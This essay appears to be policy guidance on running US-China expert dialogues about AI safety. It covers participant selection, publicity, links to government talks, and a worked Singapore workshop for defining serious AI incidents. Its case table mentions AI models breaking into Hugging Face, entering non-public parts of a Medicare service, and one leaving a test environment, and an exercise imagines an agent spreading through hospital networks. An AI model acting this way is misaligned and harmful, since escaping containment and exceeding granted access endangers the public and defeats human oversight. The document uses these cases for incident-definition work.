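An organizer can invite an institution or a named person. An invited institution chooses its own delegate, who may be a manager instead of the engineer who ran the tests. A personal invitation avoids this, although a Chinese employer can still refuse to let the person travel. Institutions are more useful for finding the right people to invite. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* recommends CAICT for evaluations and TC260 for standards, but advises approaching the particular people at TC260 who worked on AI safety, because the committee covers so many technologies.

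The next choice is whether to invite academics, company staff or people close to government. Most participants in recent Track 2 dialogues on AI have been foreign policy and military professionals, according to an article in China-US Focus, which warns that such a group may neglect the technical side of safety. Company staff know unpublished details about their models. Only five of China's ten leading developers published safety test results with at least one release over the past year, according to Concordia AI figures in *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (The Korea Times, 2026).

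But company staff are also the participants most likely to reveal or learn something that improves a model, and the US government accuses several of their employers of theft. Guest and colleagues suggest leaving out people who work to make models more capable unless the meeting needs them. Staff who test models or respond to incidents would usually be a better choice.

People with links to the state, such as Xue Lan, are useful because they can connect the companies, universities and specialist groups that understand the risks with the governments that have the power to act on them. Xiao calls this divide an "expertise-authority gap". It exists in the United States too. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, at least nine American agencies and offices help govern frontier AI, but none is clearly in charge of evaluating models, let alone of talking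 to China about them.

However, these guests may make a discussion less candid. A young engineer from Beijing may not want to contradict an adviser to the State Council, or admit a failure in front of one. American company staff may be just as careful in front of a former official who now advises their regulator. Organizers can reduce the problem by letting the engineers work alone first and bringing in the advisers once there is a result to discuss. This doesn't remove the pressure, because any guest may have to report to a ministry afterwards.

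If the meetings continue, the organizers also have to decide how many people to replace each time. Newcomers bring new expertise and spread the benefits to more people, but regulars already trust each other and know the rules. Ryan Hass of Brookings said in the institution's *From Geneva* (2026) that seven years of talks with Tsinghua included several meetings that seemed to achieve nothing, followed by sudden progress. A group that changed completely every year might never reach that point. But the members of a group that never changes end up agreeing with each other, which is a fair criticism of IDAIS. Keeping about two-thirds of the participants each time seems a reasonable compromise.

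### How much to make public

Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University took part in several Track 2 discussions on AI in China in the summer of 2026. In KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), she says that people are more candid when they don't have to reach a public consensus. A joint public statement can therefore make the conversation worse, even if nobody objects to the final text, because participants start to treat the meeting as a negotiation.

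Complete secrecy has risks. The main organizer of Asilomar thought that inviting journalists had made the scientists' recommendations more legitimate, because nobody could say they came from a secret meeting. But President Johnson's administration avoided Pugwash for fear that opponents would accuse it of dealing with communist stooges. Keeping a dialogue secret from governments isn't realistic anyway. Guest and colleagues think organizers could hide guests' names from the public but shouldn't try to hide them from governments.

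Some organizers keep the discussion private but publish the result. In October 2025, American and Chinese experts on the digital economy met off the record in Beijing. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), released afterward, contains the text they agreed on and lists the members of both delegations. The same arrangement would suit most technical dialogues, if participants can ask to be left off the list.

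A dialogue can produce a joint paper or a joint test instead of a statement. A paper takes longer than a statement, but writing one requires researchers to define their terms and defend their methods, and other scientists can check it. A joint test is better still because it can produce a fact that neither side knew, though it also raises the hardest questions about what to share. Scientists who have never worked together could reasonably begin with a short paper, then run the same harmless test separately and compare the results.

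### How expert talks can feed government talks

David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings dialogue, says a Track 2 meeting explores ideas rather than policies, and that governments can deny any connection to the result. He adds that officials rarely have time for a hundred hours of discussion or a fifty-page study of each question. Experts can do this work for them, and officials can ignore whatever they dislike.

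China cut off several military talks with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. Sarah Beran, then the top China official at the National Security Council, told KPBS that the Americans used Track 2 meetings to try out ideas for resuming the talks, then took those ideas into formal negotiations. Biden and Xi agreed in 2023 to restart the military talks. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, credits years of Track 2 discussions for the 2024 agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, while others credit the official talks in Geneva. Both may have helped, but Shanahan took part in the Track 2 discussions, so he has a reason to think well of them.

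Experts may also misjudge what governments will accept. For *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel asked past participants in official US-China dialogues and people involved in Track 2 work on AI safety to rate how valuable and how feasible twelve topics would be for a government dialogue. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former negotiators gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and using AI to fix flaws in open-source software. The Track 2 group was more hopeful about almost everything. The negotiators' pessimism may come from having watched so many agreements fail, but an organizer should probably give their view more weight because they know what happens to a proposal once it reaches a government.

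Chinese experts have made specific proposals for connecting the two kinds of talks. Xiao wants a joint technical working group that meets regularly, and named contacts in each government for AI emergencies. Xiao also asks both governments not to announce sanctions just before a dialogue, and to let scientists meet online or in third countries without damaging their chances of future travel. Cai Cuihong demands that China take part as an equal, so each side should bring the same kind of material.

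A technical dialogue needs some official interest to work. Kyle Chan of Brookings says in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) that talks need a "green light from the top in China". Some Track 2 participants told KPBS that the Trump administration pays less attention to their work than earlier administrations did. Organizers should therefore find at least one official in each country before the meeting who is willing to read the result, though they don't need that official to approve its contents.

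### A worked example: three days in Singapore

Suppose a university in Singapore wants to help experts agree on what counts as a serious AI incident. The question is narrow, and the U.S. and Chinese governments need an answer for the incident channel they announced in September. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* sets out four jobs for a standing government dialogue, starting with shared definitions, followed by routine information sharing, alert procedures and reviews after an incident.

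A similar meeting took place in London in December 2025. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026) reports that 36 experts from 12 countries spent several hours on AI incidents and disagreed about whether the definition should include near misses, deliberate misuse, and slow harms such as job losses that have no single cause. The Singapore organizers plan for more time and fewer people because they want to reach a consensus, which the London group did not try to do.

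The organizers invite 24 people, eight each from China, the United States and the rest of the world. At least four of those from the rest of the world come from countries that are not American allies.

| Role | China | United States | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who test models | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Company staff who respond to incidents | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Engineers who protect hospitals or power grids | 1 | 1 | 2 |
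| Specialists in standards and incident reporting | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Advisers with access to government | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The Chinese testers could come from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, and the standards specialists from TC260 and CAICT. The organizers would like the company staff to come from Z.ai and Moonshot.

**Screening.** A lawyer checks every guest and employer against the sanctions lists. The organizers then ask all 24 people, including the Americans, what their team works on, who funds it and whether it does military work. They turn down anyone whose team builds weapons or surveillance systems, but they don't exclude people just because another team at their university does. They also ask former colleagues whether each person keeps confidences and can disagree politely. Both governments learn the date and subject in advance.

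**Ground rules.** Guests may use what they hear but may not say who said it. They discuss only incidents that are already public, which is close to the "selective sharing" that Chan proposes as a first step for the governments. Nobody describes an unpublished vulnerability, a working jailbreak or a company's private testing methods. Chip controls and distillation are off the agenda. The London organizers transcribed their sessions and removed the names, but a recording would probably frighten people in this group. Two note-takers write a summary instead, one in each language.

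**Before the meeting**, everyone reads two proposed definitions. One is from OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), which separates incidents from hazards. China isn't an OECD member, so the organizers add Chinese documents on emergencies and AI risks to avoid seeming to start from a Western text. OECD's *Name it to tame it* explains that the OECD's wording also lets each jurisdiction decide which incidents to cover. That suits national regulators but not an alert system, which needs both governments to use the same threshold.

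Elmgren and Koh give the other definition in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. They would count a single event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behavior endangers lives or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. They exclude problems that develop slowly, and would handle attacks clearly carried out by a state through other channels.

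**Day one.** Each guest receives ten short cases and marks, alone and in writing, which of them are serious incidents. Doing this before any discussion stops people from simply following the most senior person in the room. The answers will probably differ most on cases like these:

| Case | If only actual harm counts | If near misses count | If it must need an urgent, large-scale response |
|---|---|---|---|
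| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| An OpenAI model enters non-public parts of an Australian Medicare service | Doubtful, since OpenAI found no sign that it reached patients' records | Yes | Probably not |
| Kimi K3 leaves a British test environment but attacks nobody | No | Yes | No |
| Hackers use DeepSeek's model against organizations in 14 countries | Yes, if misuse counts | Yes, if misuse counts | Depends on the damage |
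| An AI agent accidentally shuts down a large hospital (invented) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the afternoon the group writes a glossary. It needs an entry for "incident", which could be translated as *shijian* (event) or *shigu* (accident), because *shigu* doesn't easily cover a deliberate attack. It also needs an entry for *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security.

On day two the three advisers have not arrived yet, so the other 21 guests form three groups of seven, each with Chinese and American members. Each group takes one of the London disagreements and drafts a few sentences in both languages. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and the group on misuse could start from that distinction. After lunch the groups exchange drafts and invent cases that the wording handles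 badly.

On **day three**, the advisers join for an exercise in which an AI agent is spreading through hospital networks in two countries and nobody knows whether a person is directing it. An American team and a Chinese team each receive half of the technical logs and have one hour to decide whether the draft definition applies and to write a first warning. The time limit is realistic. Elmgren and Koh point out that the existing telephone link between the two defense ministries requires 48 hours' notice for a call. The exercise also tests whether a team can apply the rule about state attacks before it knows who is responsible. If it can't, the rule should apply only after someone has identified the attacker.

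The group aims for a four-page paper in English and Chinese. The definition might read: "a single event in which an AI system, through malfunction, misuse or unexpected behavior, kills or seriously injures people or shuts down a service the public depends on, or is likely to do so within days." Because this wording lists specific harms, neither government could use it to report banned political posts. Less serious events and near misses would go into a second category, and governments could share reports of these voluntarily and without hurry. The Future Society recommends a similar split for national rules, with compulsory reports for severe incidents and voluntary ones for near misses.

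The paper also includes the ten cases, a one-page form for a first warning and a list of points on which the guests still disagree. That list would probably include whether the Hugging Face break-in belongs in the upper category. The paper names guests who agree to be identified, and the advisers take it to the officials who promised to read it.

### When to stop and when to go further

The organizers should write down their conditions for continuing before the first meeting, when they have less to defend. The Singapore group should stop if someone keeps asking for private technical details after a warning, or if a guest faces punishment for something said in confidence. It should also stop if either government replaces the engineers with its own negotiators, because the meeting would then become official talks without official authority. If a newspaper or ministry misuses the paper, the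 organizers can publish a correction and continue, as long as guests from that country support it.

A political crisis is a reason to postpone a meeting or hold it online, but not to end the series. Contacts between experts may be most useful at such times, when official channels can fail. According to Elmgren and Koh, calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and again after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. One disappointing meeting isn't a good reason to end the series either, since the Brookings dialogue progressed unevenly.

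If the guests each sorted new cases alone at a second meeting and their answers matched on at least eight out of ten, the group could then rehearse a longer emergency with more realistic logs, or have a laboratory in each country run the same test on an open-weight model. It would be an even better sign if Chinese guests brought an embarrassing case from a Chinese company and Americans brought one from an American company, since neither would do this just to make the other side look bad. If someone in either government asked how to use the warning form, the organizers should offer both governments a technical briefing and let them take over the work.

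If nobody in either government has used the paper after three meetings, and the guests can't name anything they now do differently, the organizers should spend the money on something else.
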